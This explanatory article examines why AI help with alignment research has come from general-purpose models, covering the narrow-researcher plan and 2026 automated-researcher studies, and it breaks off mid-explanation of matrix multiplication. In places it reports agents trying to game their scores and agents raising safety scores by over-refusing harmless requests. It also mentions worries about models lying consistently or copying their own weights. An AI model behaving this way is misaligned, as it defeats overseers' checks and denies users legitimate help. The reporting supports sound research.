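# Why useful AI research assistants have so far been general-purpose models

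## What is meant by a narrow AI researcher?

A narrow AI researcher is a proposed AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human specialist but would lack dangerous generality, meaning the breadth of ability that would let it cause a catastrophe or escape human control if its aims, or its users' aims, were bad. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and keep doing it as the systems grow more capable. The narrow-researcher plan is the proposal to build a useful alignment researcher without dangerous generality.

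Since 2023, alignment researchers have gotten most of their practical AI help from general-purpose models. These are large language models that companies train on broad data and sell for many uses, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Whether that counts against the plan to build a narrow AI researcher depends on what "narrow" means, and people use the word for several different things. Telling these meanings apart requires knowing roughly how developers make a language model and what they build around it.

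### From pretraining to scaffold

In the first stage, pretraining, developers take a neural network, a web of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable strengths (the weights), and have it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. Developers don't choose which facts or skills the network should learn. It learns some grammar, chemistry and Python programming because they all help it predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that the data, specialist labour and computing power for a leading system built from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

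Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, and it takes much less computation than pretraining. OpenAI made InstructGPT, an early model that follows instructions, by fine-tuning its pretrained model GPT-3. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), this took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback, and people preferred the result to a pretrained model 100 times larger. A field-specialised model is a language model trained, or trained further, mainly on material from one field, such as medicine or law.

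In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from people who compare answers, as it did for InstructGPT, or from a program that checks, for example, whether code passes its tests or a proof is valid. Tasks that a program can score without expert judgement are called outcome-gradable tasks. Training on one kind of task sometimes improves a model on another kind, which researchers call transfer.

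A language model by itself only generates text. A scaffold is the software that lets it act. The scaffold gives the model instructions and a list of tools, runs the commands the model writes, and returns the output to the model, repeating until the job is finished or the budget runs out. It may also store notes for later. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a scaffold around Claude.

Developers can also skip the general model and create a purpose-built system, whose training or search procedure they design for a single kind of task. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules, is a well-known example.

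### What alignment researchers do all day

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team in 2022, described the team's routine in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) as ordinary machine-learning research, which meant looking at data, writing code, training models and looking at plots. Researchers read papers and transcripts, the long records of what a model wrote and did during a test. They write scripts that train a model or measure its behaviour. To run an experiment, they may sample thousands of answers or fine-tune a model to see whether it starts to deceive. They then judge the results, including whether the model passed the test for the intended reason or found a loophole, and choose what to try next.

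Some of these tasks are easier to define than others. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Filan asked what an automated researcher would do, and Leike divided the work into two kinds. The first was engineering that people would do anyway to make AI more capable, such as implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results. The second was questions specific to alignment, such as which experiments would improve human oversight of AI or how to make progress in understanding a model's internals. He expected the field at large to automate the engineering, and saw automating the rest as his own team's job.

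Leike estimated in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his colleagues spend only a very small fraction of their time on the second bucket, decisions that rest on research taste (the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing). But these decisions matter more than the time spent on them suggests. In his 2022 post, Leike thought that choosing better projects could make alignment work much more effective even if nobody automated any of the engineering, and he said this was the part he would least like to hand to a model he did not trust. An assistant that only writes code and one that sets the research agenda would both count as AI researchers, but they would need quite different abilities.

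### Narrow in training, in ability, in access

A system is narrow in training if it learned from a restricted range of data. AlphaFold 3, for example, learned from molecular structures and sequences, not from human writing in general. A system is narrow in ability if it can do only a few kinds of thing. Leike's example is a theorem-proving engine that takes a formal mathematical statement and returns a proof or a counterexample, with a separate program checking the proof. The engine would help with any alignment research that rests on formal mathematics, but it could not help someone plan a burglary. A system is narrow in access if its operators give it few tools and little information, as when a company runs a capable language model on machines with no internet connection and lets it see only the files for one project.

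Systems can be narrow in one of these ways and broad in another. A language model cut off from the network has narrow access but broad ability, which it keeps if it is reconnected. InstructGPT's fine-tuning data were almost exclusively in English, yet Leike told Filan that it was really good at following instructions in other languages, although when asked in German for a summary it would sometimes write the summary in English. Leike did not know why instruction-following carried over between languages while other trained behaviour, such as refusing to help with crimes, often failed to carry over to cleverly worded requests. Restricting the fine-tuning data therefore does not in itself restrict what a model can do, and developers cannot reliably predict how the training will generalize.

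Even AlphaFold 3 is hard to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among general-purpose systems because people can adapt models that predict the structures of many classes of molecule to a variety of tasks. For example, models trained to predict protein structure are also used to find where small molecules bind and to design cyclic peptides (short ring-shaped chains of amino acids). These abilities are broad for structural biology but much narrower than those of a model that can write malware and a persuasive email to go with it. Only the second kind of breadth matters to dangerous generality.

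Narrow ability is what ultimately matters for the narrow-researcher plan. Narrow training is one possible way to achieve it, and narrow access is a precaution for when the model's abilities turn out not to be narrow.

### OpenAI's plan of 2022

Leike published an early version of the plan on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, on 29 March 2022, in a post titled *A minimal viable product for alignment*. A minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Leike's version was an AI system good enough to help people find better alignment techniques, which they could then apply to its successors, so that nobody would have to solve the whole problem at once. A commenter in the online discussion of the post summarized the claim as saying that it is enough to align "narrow-ish" research models that are just above human level. The commenter also listed the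 conditions for this to work. The models must be able to do alignment research without being dangerous themselves. The training method must align them well enough to get useful research out of them. Somebody must build them before anyone builds dangerous models, and the interval between the two must be long enough for the research to make meaningful progress.

In August 2022 Leike and his colleagues John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu made the idea the third part of the company's official approach, after training models on human feedback and training models to help people evaluate other models. They knew of no solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and they thought one would be very hard to find. They proposed to build and align a system that could make faster and better progress on the problem than people can. Human researchers would shift from producing alignment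 research to reviewing it, which the three believed was substantially easier.

The narrow-researcher plan rests on a claim by OpenAI's team that matching humans at alignment research takes only "narrower" systems with "human-level capabilities in the relevant domains". The scare quotes around "narrower" are theirs. The team wrote that such systems should be easier to align than general-purpose systems or systems much smarter than humans. This combines two comparisons, one of breadth and one of skill. People can still check the work of a human-level system, which is a reason to expect less trouble from it than from a superhuman one. Separately, a system with few abilities can misbehave in fewer kinds of situation, whatever its level of skill. The team did not argue for the two separately, and a model could easily have human-level skill without being narrow.

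They chose language models as the starting point for several reasons. The models come "preloaded" with knowledge about human values from reading the internet. After pretraining alone, they are not independent agents and do not pursue their own goals in the world. They don't need unrestricted internet access to do alignment research, and people can phrase many of the research tasks as writing or coding. The first reason fits poorly with calling these models "narrower", because a model learns about human values by reading text on nearly every subject.

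In December, Leike wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that an automated researcher would not need to understand biology, physics or human society especially well and would have to exceed human level in only a few domains. In practice, his team would probably fine-tune it from a language model that does understand all those things, and might then apply "targeted brain damage" as a precaution. He would also keep it off the internet, let it talk to few people, and give it no persistent memory and little scope to set its own goals. In the terms above, this system has broad training, but its makers later reduce its abilities and restrict its access. Leike also thought it need not run arbitrary code, but he described much of the job as training models, so it is unclear who would run the experiments.

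The plan included a list of its own weak points. Using AI to help with evaluation could amplify subtle flaws in the assisting AI, and lessons from today's models might not carry over to much more capable ones. Most seriously, aligning a model that could meaningfully speed up alignment research might be no easier than aligning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. In that case the least capable useful model might "already be too dangerous" unless properly aligned, and the team would get little help from its own systems. Leike later responded to a version of this worry, which he attributed to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He said that much weaker systems could clearly help with his kind of research and that his team would be able to show this by experiment.

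### The superalignment goal of 2023

In July 2023, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment*. It had 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, and four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than humans. It planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and have many copies of it work on the larger problem. The word "narrower" does not appear in the announcement. Anthropic has since used the name automated alignment researcher, or AAR, for its own agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments.

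Leike's answers to Filan suggest that the goal was still narrow, but in a sense that the 2022 posts had not stressed. He pictured other people training a much larger model that would eventually "just be smart enough". His team would then align that model for research tasks and leave aside how to align it on everything. The team would need to trust the model only on that narrow range of work, although the model itself would be as broad as pretraining made it.

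Leike did not find a model's broad factual knowledge particularly scary. He worried about specific skills, such as a model's ability to keep up a consistent lie or copy its own weights out of the company's computers, and he wanted to measure those skills and compare them with the model's usefulness for research. Filan pressed him on whether a system that could plan, was creative enough to do the research, and was expert in how AI goes wrong would be inherently dangerous. Leike called this an empirical question, since nobody can predict the order in which a model acquires skills as it grows. He also thought the model would not need long-term goals, because researchers could give it small, well-defined tasks and chain the results together. Filan found this hard to reconcile with the ambition to automate 99.9% of the work, and it is, because somebody has to decide which small tasks matter.

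By then OpenAI's researchers had tried to use GPT-4, the company's strongest general-purpose model at the time, for alignment research. Leike said it was "just not very useful" because it was not smart enough, and he was waiting for a more capable general model. In January 2026, when he was at Anthropic, he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the automated researcher would turn out to be a series of incremental improvements to existing models.

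### What needs explaining

The people who had argued that a narrower system would suffice planned from the start to take a broad one and restrict it, and the AI help with research that arrived after 2023 came mostly from commercial general-purpose models in scaffolds. There are two kinds of explanation. The technical one is that research draws on so many abilities, and broad training supplies them so much better than narrow training, that a system with only the relevant abilities would be a poor researcher. The economic one is that a narrow researcher is feasible but nobody has had reason to pay for one, because companies that sell to millions of customers build capable general models anyway, and a laboratory can adapt one for a small fraction of what it cost to build.

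If the technical account is right, more money for narrow systems would mostly buy worse researchers, and the warning about the least capable useful model becomes pressing. If the economic account is right, a funder who cared enough could still have the narrow researcher built. Leike's position in 2023 is consistent with either account. He told Filan that an automated alignment researcher would not have to compete in the market, so his team could accept a weaker system in exchange for one it could trust. That seems to leave room for a narrow design. But he was also counting on others to train the larger model, so his team had little reason to find out whether a narrow one would have worked.

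## Which AI systems have helped with alignment and machine-learning research since 2023?

Most of the AI systems that have done alignment or machine-learning research since 2023 consist of a general-purpose model inside a scaffold that its builders adapted to the job. They differ mainly in how much of the procedure the builders fixed in advance and in who judged the results.

| System | Date | Underlying model | Purpose-built parts | Result | Who checked |
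|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's neuron explainer | May 2023 | GPT-4 | Pipeline for writing and scoring explanations | Explanations of GPT-2's neurons, mostly poor | A program, with GPT-4's help |
| Sakana AI's AI Scientist | August 2024 | Several general-purpose models | Code templates, paper-writing pipeline | Full papers on small experiments | An AI reviewer and the team |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 2025 | General-purpose models | Tree search over experiments | One workshop paper out of three above the acceptance threshold | Blind peer reviewers |
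| A3 | March 2026 | A language model that the team does not name | Fixed pipeline for generating data and fine-tuning | Lower rates of three safety failures in a small model | The team, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
| Anthropic's AARs, weak-to-strong study | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Shared forum, code store, scoring server | Score of 0.97, against 0.23 for two researchers | The team's scoring server |
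| Anthropic's AARs, study of ten failures | August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Literature survey, forum, code monitor, separate evaluator | Improvement on all ten alignment failures | The team, with tests the agents never saw |
| Agents working on unpublished research questions | Summer 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8; GPT-5.6 Sol in a repeat | Very little: general scaffolds plus AI reviewers | Agents did the engineering; reviewers rejected both papers | Researchers who had written papers on the same questions |
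| Claude inside Anthropic | August 2026 | Claude | Internal agent platform | "Leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's "research intern" | September 2026 | OpenAI's models | Coding agents | Well-defined tasks of up to a few days, under human direction | OpenAI |

### Early systems, 2023 to 2025

In May 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons, or computing units, in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 read passages of text marked with how strongly one neuron responded to each fragment, and wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to. It then predicted the neuron's responses from the description alone, and a program scored the description by comparing the predictions with the real responses. Most descriptions scored poorly. People designed every step, and GPT-4 did the parts that required reading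 and writing.

In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released AI Scientist, which used general-purpose models for every step of a small machine-learning paper, from the idea through the code and the experiment to the text. The models started from code templates that people had prepared for each topic. AI Scientist-v2 dropped the templates in 2025 and used tree search to explore variations of an experiment. The team submitted three of its manuscripts for blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Also in 2025, the company Intology reported that ACL, a leading conference on language research, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

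These acceptances are weak evidence of research ability. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that a developer can generate papers cheaply, submit many and report only the successes. Peer review is also noisy. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference sent some of its submissions to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

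### A3, a fixed pipeline for safety repairs

In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe an Automated Alignment Agent, which they built in a research programme that Anthropic runs for outside fellows. It repairs one kind of bad behaviour in a language model, starting from a single example that the user supplies. A data-generation agent proposes hypotheses about which kinds of request provoke the behaviour, and for each hypothesis the system writes 20 harmful requests and 20 similar-looking harmless ones. The agent sees how often each batch made the model misbehave, or refuse a harmless request, before it forms the next hypotheses. A fine-tuning agent then tries different training settings and mixtures of the new data with ordinary training data, reading a log of all earlier attempts before each new one.

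The team tested A3 mainly on Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct, a small open model with about seven billion weights. Its failure rate on an outside benchmark for sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) fell from 68% to 42%, while its scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed. Its score on a political neutrality benchmark rose from about 46% to 70%. Results were much weaker on Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size that easily lost its general skills during fine-tuning. The agent had to use 85% of the training budget for ordinary data to prevent this, and sycophancy fell by only a little over two percentage points.

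A3's pipeline always ends in fine-tuning or, in a lighter version, a better prompt. Its agents choose the data and settings, but not the research question or the kind of remedy to try. A3 is therefore the most specialised of the 2026 systems in the table, and its agents make the fewest research decisions.

### The weak-to-strong study

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu, Leike and colleagues gave agents much more freedom. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they had the agents work on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do, and their corrections would then contain mistakes the systems could have avoided. The experiment uses a small "teacher" model in place of the people and a larger "student" model in place of the advanced system. The teacher labels examples, making some errors, and the student learns from those labels.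 A good training method gets the student to perform as well as if every label had been right.

The score for a method is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{m - w}{c - w}$$

Here $w$ is the teacher's performance, $c$ is the student's performance after training on correct labels, and $m$ is the student's performance after training with the method being tested. If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and a student trained on correct labels would get 80%, a method that brings the student to 70% has a PGR of 0.5. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion weights, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

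Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem, each with an isolated computer, helper code for training models, the researchers' implementations of the earlier methods, and a server that scored predictions. The agents shared a forum for findings and a store for code. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague direction, such as looking at the student's internals or reweighting the data, and left the rest to the agents. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

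The difference between 0.97 and 0.23 overstates how much better the agents were. The two researchers tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and start from the researchers' code. If the two worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning on the test data, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

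The results on other data are therefore more informative. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task. The coding score was still about double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

One of the agents' methods failed to transfer to production training. When Wen and colleagues applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with the infrastructure Anthropic uses for its own models, the gain was only half a point, within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report describes it as one of the top performers, and it scored 0.78 on the original task, where another method scored 0.93. It used the student's own preferences between two answers to correct the teacher's labels,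 and those preferences were too weak to help on production data. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences badly, because they tried only one simple way of asking. They also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data on which they were found, but one failed transfer is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The team's most useful findings on general versus specialised systems concern how it built the agents. Its first designs prescribed a workflow: propose ideas, write a plan, write code, run a small test, run the full training, analyse the results. Agents without a prescribed workflow did better. When an idea rests on an untested assumption, an agent following a fixed sequence goes on to the full experiment anyway, while an unconstrained agent tends to run a small test of the assumption first. Agents also did much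 worse when given a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

Wen and colleagues also tried a more specialised method of choosing what to do next, an evolutionary search that keeps, discards and mutates ideas according to their scores, much as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does with programs. The search uses only the scores, so it may drop a whole line of work if an unstable training run makes a promising idea fail, whereas a language model can read the training logs, correct the setting and run it again. They recommend improving the language model's own iteration over improving the search.

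These findings all come from development logs. The team says the pattern was consistent across many runs, but it did not validate the findings at full scale and gives no figures for them. It did properly test one piece of structure, the vague starting directions, and found that they helped. Without them, nine agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, and their best score was almost triple the human baseline instead of more than quadruple.

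Anthropic does not present the agents as general-purpose alignment scientists. It chose weak-to-strong supervision as their task because a program can score the results, which is not true of most alignment problems.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking, privacy violations and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to find a way of training a small open model (two to seven billion weights) out of the behaviour. Three to five public benchmarks measured success. For each benchmark, the team calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that the training had closed:

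$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

It then combined the benchmarks by their geometric mean, under which a method that fails to improve even one of them scores zero.

The scaffold had more parts than in April. Four agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 first surveyed the literature and wrote a recipe for each relevant method. Five research agents then worked in parallel. In each round, an agent read the survey and the shared leaderboard, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote up its favourite as a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by training on benchmark data or on a stronger model's answers. Each approved method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result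 to a forum all five agents could read. Each agent began the next round in a fresh session, with a memory file of what it had tried. A run lasted at most 48 hours.

The agents produced 1,601 methods across the ten failures. Anthropic reports that the best method for each failure closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. In every case, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, an open-source tool in which a language model plays an adversarial user over several turns, the trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure. Hill-climbing on a single benchmark, by contrast, did not produce a fix that generalized.

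The claim that the fixes left general ability intact is less well supported. The team disqualified a method only if the model's score on a test of knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following fell clearly outside the range of measurement error, a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues write that the check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged. Anthropic's summary omits this qualification and says the fixes did not degrade capabilities.

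Some agents in both studies tried to game their scores, so the researchers screened for such attempts and say that none of the main results depends on one.

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 researchers as a human baseline. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The team implemented each idea, trained the model three times with different random seeds, and scored the results the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the best agent method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

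The team declines to call this a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers submitted one idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents revised theirs dozens of times. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards because the measurements are noisy. The size of the agents' advantage depends a good deal on which human proposals they are compared with. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human proposals closed 20% on average, but Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at 20%. Chen and colleagues read the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search through methods at a scale people can't match, and people refine what the agents find.

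Human ideas did not help the agents. The team started 30 runs from one human idea each, which the agents could abandon after a fair try, and let the agents choose their own starting points in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. Giving five parallel agents five different human ideas also made no difference. In the April study, by contrast, different starting directions helped a lot. One possible reason for the difference is that the August agents had a literature survey, which already gave them a range of starting points. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed a single published technique, and the score still kept rising.

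Section 5.3 of the paper reports an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, on the sycophancy task. After 150 methods, the complete scaffold had closed 23.3% of the gap. It closed 17.1% without the shared forum and leaderboard, 20.7% without internet access or the literature survey, and 29.4% without internet access but with a stored survey. Chen and colleagues suggest that the forum and the survey matter more than the internet, but each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same condition varied by more than these differences. The ablation also did not test removing the prescribed loop, the kind of structure that had seemed harmful in April. Much of the August structure exists to let people check the agents, so the team might have kept it even if it lowered performance somewhat.

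The August study also returned to production-scale models, and this time the agents searched directly on the large model. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to correct all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. It could create training data but not new training methods. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This result is much more encouraging than the transfer to Sonnet 4 in April. But the 65% was measured with the same audit that the agents were optimizing for, and the team did not test whether the gains would persist after further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

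When the team ran a similar search on two other large open models for a week, it found that the agents could make much larger safety gains by having the model refuse more harmless requests. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48 on the combined safety score, but the evaluator rejected it for over-refusal. The best acceptable attempt scored about 22. Only the evaluator's rule against over-refusal stopped the agents from taking this route, and people had to foresee the problem and write that rule.

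### Research without a score

The agents in these Anthropic studies had a numerical score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues, from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, tested agents without one. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, and gave each question to an agent. They then asked researchers who had written the human papers to grade the agent's paper as conference reviewers would. Since neither human paper was public, the agents could not look up the answer or remember it from training. One question was about the structure and controllability of language models' personas. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data.

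The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, as in the August study, but inside OpenClaw, a general-purpose open-source scaffold. They had six days, $3,000 of model use per paper, money for graphics processors, a virtual computer and access to the open web. The team added general instructions for machine-learning research but nothing specific to either question.

The reviewers gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They praised the literature reviews and the agents' first hypotheses, which resembled their own early ideas. The agents also did all the engineering, including repairing crashing rented machines, running hundreds of experiments and compiling finished documents. People had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the scaffold. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get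 stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents failed at deciding what to do. The personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, having seen some positive results from the first. The tables agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, using mostly artificial test data, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

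Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI review tool never recommended acceptance. Its reviews included many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, mixed with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

To test whether a better scaffold would help, the team repeated the tables experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold. The team judged that the same weaknesses recurred, although this agent did find a real dataset to test on. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for writing. After early trials, the team had also tried to improve OpenClaw by giving the logs to Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on single runs, and none of them seemed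 to address the main problems.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The grades were so low that I would not expect blind reviewers to have accepted either paper. The team has published the reviews and the logs of one run so others can judge. It could not test Fable 5 as the researcher because Anthropic has deliberately limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research.

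Chen's agents and those of Kirgis and colleagues ran on the same model in the same summer but got very different results. Different scaffolds may explain some of the gap, but GPT-5.6 Sol did no better in a different scaffold. The difference in tasks seems more important, because Chen's agents could find out within an hour or so whether an idea had worked, whereas the agents writing for NeurIPS had to judge for themselves whether they had found anything interesting.

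### The laboratories' own figures

Anthropic and OpenAI report much heavier use of AI in their own research than these experiments could capture. In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic based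 the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median user was spending more than $600 a day on agents at the company's public prices. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. They intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

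Nobody outside the two companies has verified these figures, and both companies sell the models they describe. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that public evidence on this kind of automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Some of the numbers also measure activity more than progress. OpenAI counts everybody in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure and manage projects. It also notes that its researchers now run more experiments partly because they have more computing power. According to The Decoder, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so writing code faster may not speed up research by the same amount.

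The companies' accounts and the independent experiment by Kirgis and colleagues agree that the agents are good at well-specified engineering. An earlier survey of Anthropic's engineers and researchers found that they used Claude most often to fix errors and understand existing code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a system can rerun the code behind a published paper and obtain the same results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. Kirgis and colleagues found the agents weak at choosing research directions, which OpenAI says its people still do.

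### Which parts were general and which were specialised

In every 2026 research experiment where the model is named, it was one that Anthropic or OpenAI sells for many other purposes. The basic tools were general too: a computer for running code, web search, and files for notes. Kirgis and colleagues had earlier used much the same combination, OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6, to build and publish an iPhone app.

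People supplied the specialised parts, most of which concerned judging the results. For the August study, Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark before accepting it. They also chose the hidden tests and wrote the rules that the monitor enforced. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to shift from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize without overfitting.

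The amount of specialised procedure varied much more. A3 had a fixed pipeline, the August agents chose their own methods within a fixed loop, and the April agents had almost no prescribed procedure. These systems worked on different problems, so their results can't show which arrangement is best. No team in the table published a comparison with a field-specialised model or a purpose-built system on the same research task. The closest is the April team's trial of evolutionary search, but the team gives no numbers for it, and a general-purpose model was still running the experiments.

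## Where have purpose-built systems done better?

Researchers tried to automate machine-learning research with narrow systems well before language models could write working code. Their main attempt was neural architecture search, in which one program designs neural networks and another trains and tests them. The results were mixed, but purpose-built systems have clearly succeeded elsewhere, and alignment researchers now rely on some of them.

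### Neural architecture search

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le trained a small network, the controller, to design another network one choice at a time. A program built and trained that network, then measured its accuracy on held-out data. That accuracy was the reward for training the controller by reinforcement learning. Anthropic's agents followed a similar loop in 2026, but they wrote their own code, whereas the controller could only pick from options people had listed.

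The search took a lot of computing because every design needed its own training run. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), Zoph and Le used 800 graphics processors for two weeks to get competitive results on two standard tests, CIFAR-10 (classifying small photographs) and Penn Treebank (predicting the next word of a text). Two later systems took 2,000 and 3,150 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day.

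In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested how much the elaborate search contributed by replacing it with random selection. Their program drew designs at random, trained each one briefly, and at each stage trained only the best quarter for longer. It tried more than 300 designs for Penn Treebank in two GPU-days, the same computing budget as DARTS, a leading specialised method. Earlier papers had compared their methods with either one or eight random designs.

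The Penn Treebank scores are perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Random search scored 56.4 and DARTS 55.7. A second version of random search saved training each candidate design from scratch by having them all share one set of weights. It scored 55.5, better than any earlier architecture search, but a worse 56.5 when repeated with different random seeds. A hand-designed network scored 54.4. On CIFAR-10, the specialised method did slightly better than random search. DARTS misclassified 2.76% of images on average, compared with 2.85% for random search with shared weights and 3.03% for the version without them. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 recent papers on new search methods from leading conferences, and could not exactly reproduce any of them.

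Random search did well because people had already narrowed the choice of designs. For Penn Treebank, a design consisted of eight nodes, each applying one of four simple functions to the output of an earlier node. A few hundred random draws turned up a design that nearly matched the specialised methods, so good designs must have been fairly common in that space. The learned search, the most specialised part of these systems, did little better than choosing at random from the options people had written down. The comparison didn't include a general-purpose model, so it can't settle whether broad systems do this job better.

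### From AlphaTensor to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's work on fast matrix multiplication allows a closer comparison, because the company used a purpose-built system in 2022 and general-purpose models in 2025.

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) by the school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles 4×4 matrices with 49. The savings grow with matrix size, because people can cut a large matrix into blocks and treat each block as a single entry. If a 4×4 method uses $R$ multiplications, the number of operations needed to multiply $N \times N$ matrices grows as $N^{\log_4 R}$. The exponent is about 2.807 for 49 multiplications and 2.792 for 48.

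Finding such a method amounts to writing a fixed three-dimensional grid of zeros and ones, the matrix multiplication tensor $T_n$, as a sum of simple terms:

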